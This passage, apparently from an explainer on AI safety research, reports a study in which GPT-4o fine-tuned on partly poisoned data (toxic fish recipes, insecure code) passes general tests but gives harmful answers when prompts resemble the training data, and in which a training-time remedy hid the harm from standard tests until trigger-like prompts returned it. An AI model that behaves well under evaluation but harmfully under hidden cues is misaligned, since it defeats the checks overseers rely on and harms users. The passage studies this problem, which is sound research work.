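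A trial can still miss harmful behavior that appears mainly when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions. When the questions mentioned the sea or fishing, it sometimes did, including in 8.7% of its answers to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. They trained another version on a mixture of ordinary chat and insecure code. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were harmful. The rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code.

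These models learned from examples rather than a reward, so the result applies to reward training only by analogy. But Dubiński and colleagues also tested describing the bad behaviour as acceptable during training, a remedy that had worked for Jose and Stastny. The harm no longer appeared in standard tests, though prompts resembling the training instruction brought it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. Training the model on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.
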